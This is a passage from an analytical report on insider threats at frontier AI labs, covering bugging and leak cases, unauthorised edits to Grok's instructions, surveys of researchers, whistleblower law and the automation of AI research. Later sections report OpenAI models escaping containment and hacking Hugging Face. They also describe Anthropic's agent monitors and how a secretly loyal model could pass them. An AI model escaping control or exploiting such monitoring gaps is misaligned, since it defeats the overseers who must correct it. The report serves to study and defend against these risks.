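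Prosecutors also say he used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to ask about meeting rooms and where executives would be, and that someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build and hide a recorder. An AI assistant that can search a company's documents makes such reconnaissance quicker, because an insider no longer has to know which colleague to ask or which folder to open. It may also leave a record of every question.

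OpenAI thought the device had been in place for only about two days. Prosecutors later said they had found recordings of dozens of meetings throughout September. If they are right, the recording had gone on for weeks before anyone noticed. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) describes their claim that the suspect kept AI-generated transcripts and sorted the audio by date and content. At least one recording allegedly captured a meeting with representatives of a foreign government.

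Nobody has established the engineer's motive. AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) quotes a filing in which prosecutors suggested that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. NDTV reports, citing another filing, that a Saudi royal in regular contact with him had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers deny any covert ties to the Saudi government. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting, says the lawyers portray him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse motive.

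The charge is much narrower than the early publicity suggested. Alfozan is charged with one count of intercepting private conversations, not with espionage or theft. He faces a maximum of five years in prison and has pleaded not guilty. In mid-November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign state. A week later they told a court they had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because an engineer may hold such material for legitimate reasons. The judge at that hearing, Alex Tse, said there was "no spy story" at present and granted bail on a $1 million bond, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

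The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Most of what the public knows so far comes from the prosecution. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that the trial judge was worried the defence was not getting all the evidence it should.

Alfozan's record would have impressed most recruiters. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* lists degrees or study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Berkeley, and a senior engineering job at Meta. A government-style investigator would have asked about his Saudi contacts, but these were hardly secret. The Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, and OpenAI was also meeting Saudi officials. The contacts prosecutors emphasise date from August and September 2026, more than a year after he joined. If the allegations are true,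 his questions about executives' movements were a better warning than anything in his past, although many harmless employees also look up meeting rooms.

### Engineers who leave for a competitor

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had taken confidential material about its chatbot, Grok, before moving to OpenAI. In October 2026, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint still described this as a claim. The article also mentioned litigation between OpenAI and Apple over allegations that departing employees took files to their new jobs.

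Lawsuits like these are weak evidence of malicious insiders. The company that sues competes with the new employer and may gain from delaying that rival's work or discouraging its own staff from leaving. Even if everything xAI alleges is true, screeners would have had to predict at hiring that the engineer would one day leave and take files with him. Most engineers change jobs, so predicting that a candidate will eventually leave doesn't help a company choose among them. Monitoring downloads in the weeks around a resignation is a more promising safeguard.

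### The changes to Grok's instructions

The clearest public example of staff altering a deployed AI system also comes from xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had standing instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said publicly that an employee had added the instructions without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The company reversed the change.

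The second change had a more visible effect. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had altered Grok's instructions without authorisation early on 14 May to make it respond in a particular way on a political topic. The change broke company policy and bypassed the usual review. xAI did not name the person or give a motive in its statement, but it promised tighter checks on such edits.

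These incidents are closer than Ding's case to the tampering that worries people who write about secret loyalties, although they involved no stolen files or foreign state. An insider needed only one edit to change what a widely used system told the public. The edit was crude enough for users to notice, because an answer about baseball would turn into one about South Africa. A slight preference for one company's products might have gone unnoticed for months. Unlike instructions, a disposition trained into the weights is not easy to read or replace.

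The only evidence that nobody authorised the changes is xAI's own statement. The first change protected Musk, the company's owner, from criticism, and the second took up a subject he had often posted about. This does not show that he or any other executive ordered them, but a company in this position has an obvious reason to blame a lone employee, and outsiders cannot check its account.

Interview questions would probably not have prevented either edit. If Babuschkin's account is right, the first employee thought he was helping the company, so he might have scored well on a test of loyalty to xAI. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have been more useful, provided that nobody could bypass the requirement.

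### False identities and borrowed access

Anthropic wrote in the filing for its 2026 share offering that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

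A company preparing to sell shares has to disclose serious risks, which makes the statement more credible than a security firm's sales pitch. But the company also has a reason to list every risk it can think of, and the statement doesn't specify how many such applicants there were or whether any were hired. Their motives are also unclear. Prosecutors have traced some applicants with false identities at other US companies to North Korea, which uses remote workers to earn money. That doesn't mean Anthropic's applicants came from there, or that they wanted its models rather than its salaries.

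Screening at hiring suits this problem better than any other problem in the table. An employer can compare documents with the person who presents them, call former employers and insist on meeting a remote recruit before sending a laptop. These checks don't require judging anyone's character, but they would not stop a spy who applies under her own name with a genuine degree.

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, an unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model with advanced cyberattack abilities, in April, on the day the company released it to selected organisations. The group reportedly used access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor, so the breach bypassed Anthropic's own recruitment. Using a model through someone else's access is less serious than copying its weights, because the company can cut off the access.

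It has not been established whether anyone at the contractor deliberately let the group in. If someone did, this was an insider case. Otherwise, it may have been carelessness or a break-in. Either way, screening Anthropic's own recruits more thoroughly would not have changed the outcome. Screening could have reduced the risk only if Anthropic had also set standards for the contractor's staff. It could also have given them less access.

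The same essay mentions two mistakes at Anthropic in March 2026 in which everyone involved may have meant well. A badly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

### What the cases cannot show

The list is too short to show which kind of malicious insider is most common, or how common malicious insiders are. Even if none of 1,000 people with access to model weights had ever misused it, the true rate of malicious people could still be one in a thousand. The clean record would be strong evidence only against rates of about three in a thousand or more, at which the chance that all 1,000 are harmless is 5% or less. Some of the 1,000 might also be malicious but not yet have acted.

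It also contains only the people who were noticed, some of whom were not very careful. Ding pitched his company to investors while he still worked for Google. Whoever altered Grok in May 2025 made it talk about South Africa to people who had asked about something else. An insider who sold a few facts from memory would leave much less evidence. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that sells security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". That would mean companies catch about one in seven, but he offered no data, and his business benefits if clients believe him.

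Companies may also know of cases they haven't disclosed. They have little to gain from publicity, which can frighten investors and show other insiders what worked. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of information about incidents and threats as the second-highest priority in AI security. Until companies share more, a rise in public cases could mean that insiders are becoming more active, that companies are catching more of them, or that companies are more willing to disclose cases.

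The list also depends on where investigators look. The FBI's director called the protection of American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities when he announced Alfozan's arrest, so foreign engineers with links to their home governments are likely to attract attention. Federal prosecutors have also charged three engineers in California with taking trade secrets from Google and other companies and allegedly sending confidential data to places including Iran, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. But these prosecutions cannot show that foreign staff are more dangerous than Americans unless investigators look equally hard at both.

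Companies probably look less closely at their leaders. Aernout Reijmer, former head of security at the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimates in The Straits Times' *Help wanted* that 90% of companies ignore the risk that a spy might entrap an executive. None of the six cases in the table involves a named senior executive, but such cases would probably go unnoticed if hardly any companies checked for them.

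Most of the known cases concern commercial secrets. Ding took designs for data centres, which might help someone build a powerful model. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview had a potentially dangerous tool, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it for a catastrophic attack. These cases make theft by insiders a realistic concern, but they provide much less evidence about whether an insider would sabotage a model or help someone seize power.

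Outsiders can also get into these companies by taking over employees' accounts, even when those employees would pass any test of character. In July 2026, according to NDTV, three security researchers used one of Anthropic's models to take over the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees. They reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository, and then reported what they had found.

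Nobody has shown that a malevolent personality caused any of these cases. Ding deceived his employer for more than a year, and the judge said he had "hurt people along the way". Ambition and the prospect of running his own company are enough to explain that, and many people without strongly elevated dark traits have lied for smaller rewards. Alfozan's motive is still in dispute, and Babuschkin described the first Grok employee as well-meaning. The cases therefore do not directly support screening for dark traits. They are not much of an argument against it either, because nobody has published an assessment of these people's personalities, and a malevolent person with enough self-control would be among the last to be caught.

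## Who does AI research, and what is known of their values

The known insider cases involve a handful of people in an industry that employs thousands. Whether a company could have identified them depends partly on what their colleagues are like, and there is little evidence about that. Most of the statistics describe people who publish AI papers, many of whom work at universities and have never had access to a frontier model's weights.

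### Counting the workforce

Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have quickly added thousands of employees. But a company's total headcount is a poor guide to how many people could do serious harm, because it includes recruiters and sales staff who cannot access the model weights and usually leaves out the contractors who prepare training data.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 Just Security article that cites the estimate, adds that figures for individual companies are not public. The share who are foreign nationals must be smaller than 70%, because the estimate includes American citizens who were born abroad and may also include people born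 in the United States who took a degree abroad.

The same article cites two figures from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo built from the author lists of conference papers. The article says that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of Chinese-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. The second figure presumably describes a narrower group than all Chinese-educated AI researchers, since China has a large AI industry of its own. A first degree also doesn't reveal a researcher's citizenship or loyalties.

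Most AI researchers seem to be men. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people, of whom 81% were men and 18% were women. Most of them (77%) worked at universities or research organisations rather than companies.

AI research has been moving from universities into companies, which makes evidence based on published papers less useful each year. O'Donovan and colleagues recruited participants through their published papers and expect commercial secrecy to make researchers harder to reach. Frontier companies are also publishing less at the main conferences, so someone who spends three years improving a secret model may not appear in any count of conference authors.

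### What researchers say about risk

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with people at universities and at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Alliancy's French article *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* covers a more recent poll by the website Cybernews.

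| Survey | When | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, from 92 countries |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six leading conferences and journals |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 leading researchers at companies and universities |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers |

Few people answer such surveys. AI Impacts had replies from about 10% of the 19,874 people it invited. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, and 5.3% completed the questionnaire. The 7.6% response rate they report corresponds to everyone who started it. People who responded may care more about the subject than those who did not, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few people from frontier companies.

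The two large surveys seem to disagree about how much researchers fear a catastrophe. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18%. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% of their respondents wrote about existential risk.

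Both results can be true, because a researcher may see a one in ten chance of disaster and still worry more about fake videos at the next election. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It put worries about controlling AI, superintelligence, human disempowerment and unspecified safety problems into four other categories. Adding those brings the total to at most about 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories.

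O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts undermines its own results by treating researchers as forecasters, which hides how uncertain they are. The survey's leader says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. The dispute matters less for screening, because settling it would not show what a respondent would do with access to a dangerous model.

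Misuse is a more common worry than extinction. In the free-text answers, 10.6% of respondents named malicious use, the largest category, and another 9.9% named misuse. About 70% of AI Impacts' respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses. In the Cybernews poll, 37.9% called malicious use the main danger of the next ten years.

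Most of these people were probably not thinking of their colleagues, so their answers may not show support for screening. O'Donovan and colleagues defined malicious use as deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article about the same survey, remarks that "misuse" can be a catch-all that leaves unclear who is responsible. Only 3.9% of respondents named concentration of power in a few hands, and 2.1% criticised big technology companies.

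Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In the Cybernews poll of 103 people, nearly 40% wanted to slow down and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Opinion may have shifted after July 2026, when some of OpenAI's models escaped containment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, but the results could also differ because of who happened to answer such a small poll.

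There is less evidence on company staff, and it doesn't show a sharp divide between them and academics. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than academics to think that the public worries too much about AI. However, 43% of them said that companies should need creators' explicit permission to use their work as training data, close to the 47% among academics. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI could set off explosive growth by automating its own development. Twenty of the 25 people interviewed, from both groups, called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

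Two-thirds of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. An earlier report on the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), says that researchers want AI to reflect human values. These answers would not help an interviewer find a dangerous candidate, because a malicious applicant could agree with both statements.

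### Military work and trust in institutions

Much of the evidence on AI researchers' views of military work is several years old. In a 2019 survey of 524 authors from two leading conferences, respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military uses, such as logistics. They put a lot of trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, a moderate amount in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries.

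CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, a survey of AI professionals, found that only a minority trusted the US government and military to develop AI for the public's benefit. Respondents trusted the military less than the American public did, but had more general trust in the government. In their 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked how governments should change their spending on AI research, and respondents were much keener on healthcare and education than on military work.

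Since then, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had banned military applications, have gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). An engineer who joined one of them in 2022 because of the ban may now work for a defence supplier without having changed her views. If the company's security staff treated her objections to military work as a sign of disloyalty, they would be suspicious of a view that was common in the field when the company hired her.

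### Who joins, who stays and who leaves

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that organisations come to employ similar people through three processes. People apply to places that suit them (attraction), the organisation hires those who seem to fit (selection), and those who fit badly tend to leave (attrition). A company that talks constantly about winning a race will get more applications from competitive people. Its managers will favour them in interviews, and a recruit who keeps asking to slow down may leave within two years.

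The model is harder to apply to researchers who fear what advanced AI could do, because the same fear leads some of them to join a frontier company and others to refuse or leave. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article in SMARTmania, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight.

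Other people leave when the company changes. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon and resigning after it did. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". This looks like the attrition Schneider described, but many of Coxon's colleagues apparently agreed with him. "It's what we've all been saying," one of them wrote in a staff chat quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

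Some of the people who stayed are worried too. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. An early copy of the list, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 names, 533 of them from Anthropic. Anthropic may attract worried people, and colleagues there may also have encouraged one another to sign.

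Newspapers report an unrepresentative sample of departures. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and says that its interviews include too many members of safety teams. Researchers who turn down a job offer on principle, or resign without telling anyone why, are missing from both. Overall retention rates would not show whether a company was losing its more cautious staff, because people also leave for money or to move closer to their parents. To find out, the company would have to ask people about their views when they joined, and then compare those who left with those who stayed.

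Hiring may also change the make-up of a growing company's workforce more than resignations do. Suppose 30% of a company's 1,000 employees would refuse to work on weapons. If 20% of the refusers and 10% of everyone else leave in a year, refusers fall to about 28% of those who remain. If the company then grows to 2,000 employees, and only 15% of the new hires would refuse, the share falls to about 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, but anyone worried about losing principled staff should probably look at recruitment as well as resignations.

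The same three steps might affect how many malevolent people a company employs. Frontier companies now offer great power and money, so they may attract more such people than universities do. But a company that hires through the recommendations of careful researchers might turn some of them away. Schneider's model predicts only that colleagues will become more alike, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

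### Whether nationality or diversity predicts misuse

Several Trump administration officials have described employing Chinese nationals at AI companies as a national security vulnerability, according to Mint. There is some basis for asking about foreign ties, since about a third of the American spies in Herbig's 2008 study were born abroad, well above the foreign-born share of the US population, though investigators may also look harder at immigrants.

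Even a real difference between groups would be weak evidence about any one person. Suppose one employee in a thousand is malicious, but the figure among nationals of one country is three in a thousand. Then 997 of every 1,000 people from that country are harmless. If a company of 1,000 replaced 300 employees from that country with other people, it would employ 0.6 fewer malicious people on average, or one fewer for every 500 people excluded.

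Even if we generously assume a threefold difference, such a ban would be only slightly more efficient than a weak character test, which rejects roughly 600 applicants for each malicious person avoided. The company would also lose nearly a third of its workforce. Just Security instead recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, such as ongoing business ties with a foreign state. This takes more work than checking passports, but it focuses on things that could lead to a betrayal.

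Some people hope a more varied workforce would make misuse less likely. A little evidence suggests it would bring more kinds of objection. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men, and women felt more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. But these differences do not show that women and men differ in how likely they are to copy a model's weights, or to refuse an order to help someone else do it.

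A diverse workforce could help more with the two-person rule, which depends on independent judgement. But different backgrounds don't guarantee independence, since the members of a team drawn from ten countries may all own shares in the company and report to the same manager. Nobody has shown that misuse is less common in more diverse AI teams.

### The missing study of dark traits

Nobody appears to have published a study of dark traits among AI researchers. The large surveys asked about their opinions, which are a poor substitute for measuring personality. Companies therefore have no good estimate of how many of their staff have such traits.

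A sound study of dark traits in AI research would have to start with staff who can read model weights or change a model's training. The researchers would need lists of these staff from the companies, because conference papers don't show who has access. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, took another route by inviting employees of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to an anonymous survey about their concerns and how their employers manage risk. It planned to use "verified entry points" to check that respondents worked there, and promised not to rank the companies, so that respondents would have no reason to flatter their own. The survey was not about personality, but a study of dark traits could use similar safeguards.

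Low response rates would be a bigger problem here than in a survey of opinions. If 2% of staff had a trait, and those people were half as likely as others to answer, the study would find it in only about 1% of respondents. Even without that bias, measuring a share of 2% to within half a percentage point would take around 3,000 responses. At the 10% response rate of the AI Impacts survey, the study would have to invite 30,000 people, far more than are likely to have sensitive access. It would therefore have to cover several companies and persuade most of the eligible staff to take part.

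AI researchers would only take part in a survey of their personality traits if they trusted that their employer would never see their answers. An outside team would have to hold the data and agree in advance to publish the results, whatever they were. The survey should use the same questions as studies of the general population and adjust for age and sex. Men tend to score higher on dark traits, so a workforce that is 80% male could score above the general population even if its men and women were typical of their sex. Ratings by colleagues would help to identify some people who describe themselves too kindly, though not the most skilled manipulators.

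The team could also test Schneider's model directly by measuring people when they joined and again some years later, to see whether those with strong dark traits were more likely to stay and whether managers promoted them faster. Executives would be the most important group to include and the hardest to keep anonymous, because each company has so few. The team could pool executives from several companies and publish only the combined figure, though that would hide any company whose leaders stood out.

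## Staff as a check on misuse by their own company

The staff a company screens can also protect the public from the company. Screening does little to stop a chief executive who wants to misuse the models, because he has power over the people who do the screening. But he still needs other people to do most of the work, and they can refuse, leak documents, resign or go to a regulator. Preventing this kind of misuse therefore depends on the values of ordinary staff as well as those of the worst individual.

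### Why a leader needs willing staff

Suppose a chief executive wants his company's next model to have a secret loyalty to him. He needs people to prepare the training examples, run the training and explain away any odd test results. If the job needs *k* people, and each independently has a chance *q* of refusing and alerting somebody who can stop it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. The same formula earlier gave the chance that a company employs at least one malicious person.

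| People the job needs (*k*) | Each objects with a chance of 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | over 99% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 36% |

These values of *q* are illustrative, since nobody has measured *q*. If a job needs 100 people, even a mostly compliant workforce will probably include at least one objector, but if it needs only five, much more depends on how principled each person is.

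A real plotter would do better than the table suggests. He would choose the most loyal engineers and divide the work so that most of them saw only a harmless part. Refusing is also a much weaker check than reporting, because if an engineer refuses, a manager can quietly move them to another team and give the job to a colleague.

The formula also implies that limiting access has a drawback. A company that cuts the number of people who can reach its training systems from 1,000 to 50 is less likely to have a malicious person among them, but it also loses 950 people who might have noticed a malicious order. It could avoid part of this loss by letting more people see changes than make them. For example, a few dozen people might be able to change a model's training, while several hundred could read the record of every change.

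### What staff protests have achieved

Staff at AI companies have organised several large protests, with mixed results.

| Letter | Signatories | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, April 2018 | More than 3,000 at first, about 4,000 later | Cancel a Pentagon contract and never build warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out weapons work, but dropped that pledge in 2025 |
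| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 employees | Reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive; the board to resign | Altman returned within days and most of the board left |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Freedom to criticise the companies and to report risks | OpenAI had dropped its harshest exit terms weeks earlier; legislators later took up the issue |
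| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Nearly 1,000 staff of Google and OpenAI | Resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI | Google signed a deal with the Pentagon |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,300 staff of frontier companies | US support for international tools to slow AI development if necessary | Endorsements from OpenAI and a congressman; President Trump rejected new rules |

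About a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in military drone footage. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers had also refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military contracts, and that managers postponed the feature. This is the best example of staff stopping something their employer wanted to do. But other contractors continued the Pentagon's work, and Google's promise not to build weapons lasted less than seven years.

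The later letter on military work came after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. This protest may have achieved less than the one in 2018 because a company that sided with its staff in 2026 also had to fear government retaliation, whereas Google in 2018 had risked losing a fairly small contract and some of its engineers.

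The OpenAI letter of 2023 was the most successful of the five, and it succeeded against the board that was supposed to oversee the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board, which ran OpenAI's controlling non-profit, had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff then signed the letter, threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

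The staff may have been right to oppose Altman's dismissal. The board never explained its reasons in detail, and a law firm's review later found that his conduct did not require his removal. But the staff also had a financial interest in the outcome, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, depended on the company surviving. A workforce that can remove a board for dismissing a popular chief executive might also protect one who deserves to be dismissed.

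"Pacing the Frontier" was hardly a revolt either. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to stop. They also disagreed among themselves (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Anthropic had already called in June for a verifiable way to slow or pause development (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), so its employees who signed were supporting their employer's position.

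It is hard to tell what the letter changed. OpenAI said afterwards that it hoped to contribute to such work, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and Altman said the breach itself had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems also predates the letter by five days. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" in September.

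Staff could organise these letters because they already knew about the drone contract or the dismissal. An engineer who is one of five people aware of a hidden loyalty can't circulate a petition about it. These cases therefore show more about staff influence over policy than about their ability to stop a conspiracy.

### What it costs to object

Frontier companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares, which employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. Someone whose savings are mostly in these shares has a strong reason not to damage the company or anger the people who run it.

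In 2024 OpenAI made Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, choose between keeping nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned and remaining free to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Until then the terms had applied to former staff, who are especially useful as witnesses because they know what happened inside the company and no longer have a job there to lose.

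Kokotajlo and the other signatories of "A Right to Warn" asked companies to stop using such agreements. They also asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, a culture that allowed open criticism, and no retaliation against people who went public after other routes had failed.

Fear of retaliation is difficult to measure. Of the first 1,134 people to sign the letter "Pacing the Frontier", 267 (nearly a quarter) withheld their names, according to the copy that akrolsmir posted, although several of the industry's leaders had signed it. Some may have just wanted to avoid publicity.

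Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger laws, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees who were thinking of speaking up may decide not to risk it.

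### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority or to someone inside the company with the power to act. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their directors and officers, except anyone a report accuses, so a report accusing the chief executive would not be shared with that person.

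The law also covers only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers and all outside contractors. The danger must be catastrophic, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who found colleagues training a model to favour the chief executive would have to argue that this created a risk on that scale, or that the company had broken one of the law's other rules.

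As of the end of November 2026, no federal law specifically protected AI whistleblowers. The main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November. No committee had yet taken up the House version for amendment and a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In June, Grassley and a colleague also proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by mid-November.

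Grassley's bill would protect people who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the most important difference from existing rules. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government, they argue, it is unclear whether current law would have protected the employee. The bill also covers reports of weak security that could let a foreign power steal AI technology, so it would help employees who are worried about spies among their colleagues as well as about their bosses.

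AIWI wants to add a ban on using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports. It also wants courts to be able to issue an order against a company once there is reasonable cause to think it has retaliated, before the employee has won her case. Finally, it wants protection for people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. This is harder to justify than the other proposals because nobody can withdraw a published secret, but without it, a whistleblower whom the authorities ignore has no protected option left.

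Legal protection also comes late. An employee who wins a case after three years may get her salary back, but by then the company has deployed the model. The law helps mainly if it makes people willing to speak up early.

### How automation weakens the check

A plotter who can give the work to AI systems needs fewer people. If automation cut the number of people needed for a job from 20 to two, and each person had a 5% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one would object would fall from 64% to 10%.

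In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of the share of its AI research and development done by its own model, Claude. The scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI and explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured reached AL5.

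Anthropic produced these figures about itself, using internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Nobody outside the company has reproduced them. The 26% is a share of work, so it does not mean that a quarter of the researchers have become unnecessary. A human still supervises every task that Claude leads and could in principle notice a malicious one. Claude may also lead a larger or smaller share of the most sensitive work, such as the final stage of training, than the average suggests.

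The index therefore doesn't measure how many people could still stop a misuse, which depends on whether supervisors understand what they are approving. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and staff looked at about 50 of those.

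That may be a sensible way to catch agents that go wrong, but an agent that inserts a secret loyalty on the chief executive's orders is doing what its user asked. A monitor that mainly looks for disobedience could miss it. Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web, because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. Competition will push companies to let AI do more of the reviewing too, and then a change may be both written and reviewed by AI.

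Automation could also help the remaining staff. AI agents leave logs, which auditors can read later without relying on a human conspirator's memory or honesty. The few researchers a company still needs may be harder to replace, so their threats to resign could be more effective, at least until AI can do their jobs too.

### Whether AI systems could refuse instead

If AI systems replace employees who might have refused unlawful orders, a developer could train the systems to refuse them. Models already decline many requests to help with crimes. A model has no income or shares to lose, so it might refuse where an employee afraid of losing them would comply. If every copy of a widely used model refused to help with a coup, a plotter would need other people or systems to do the work.

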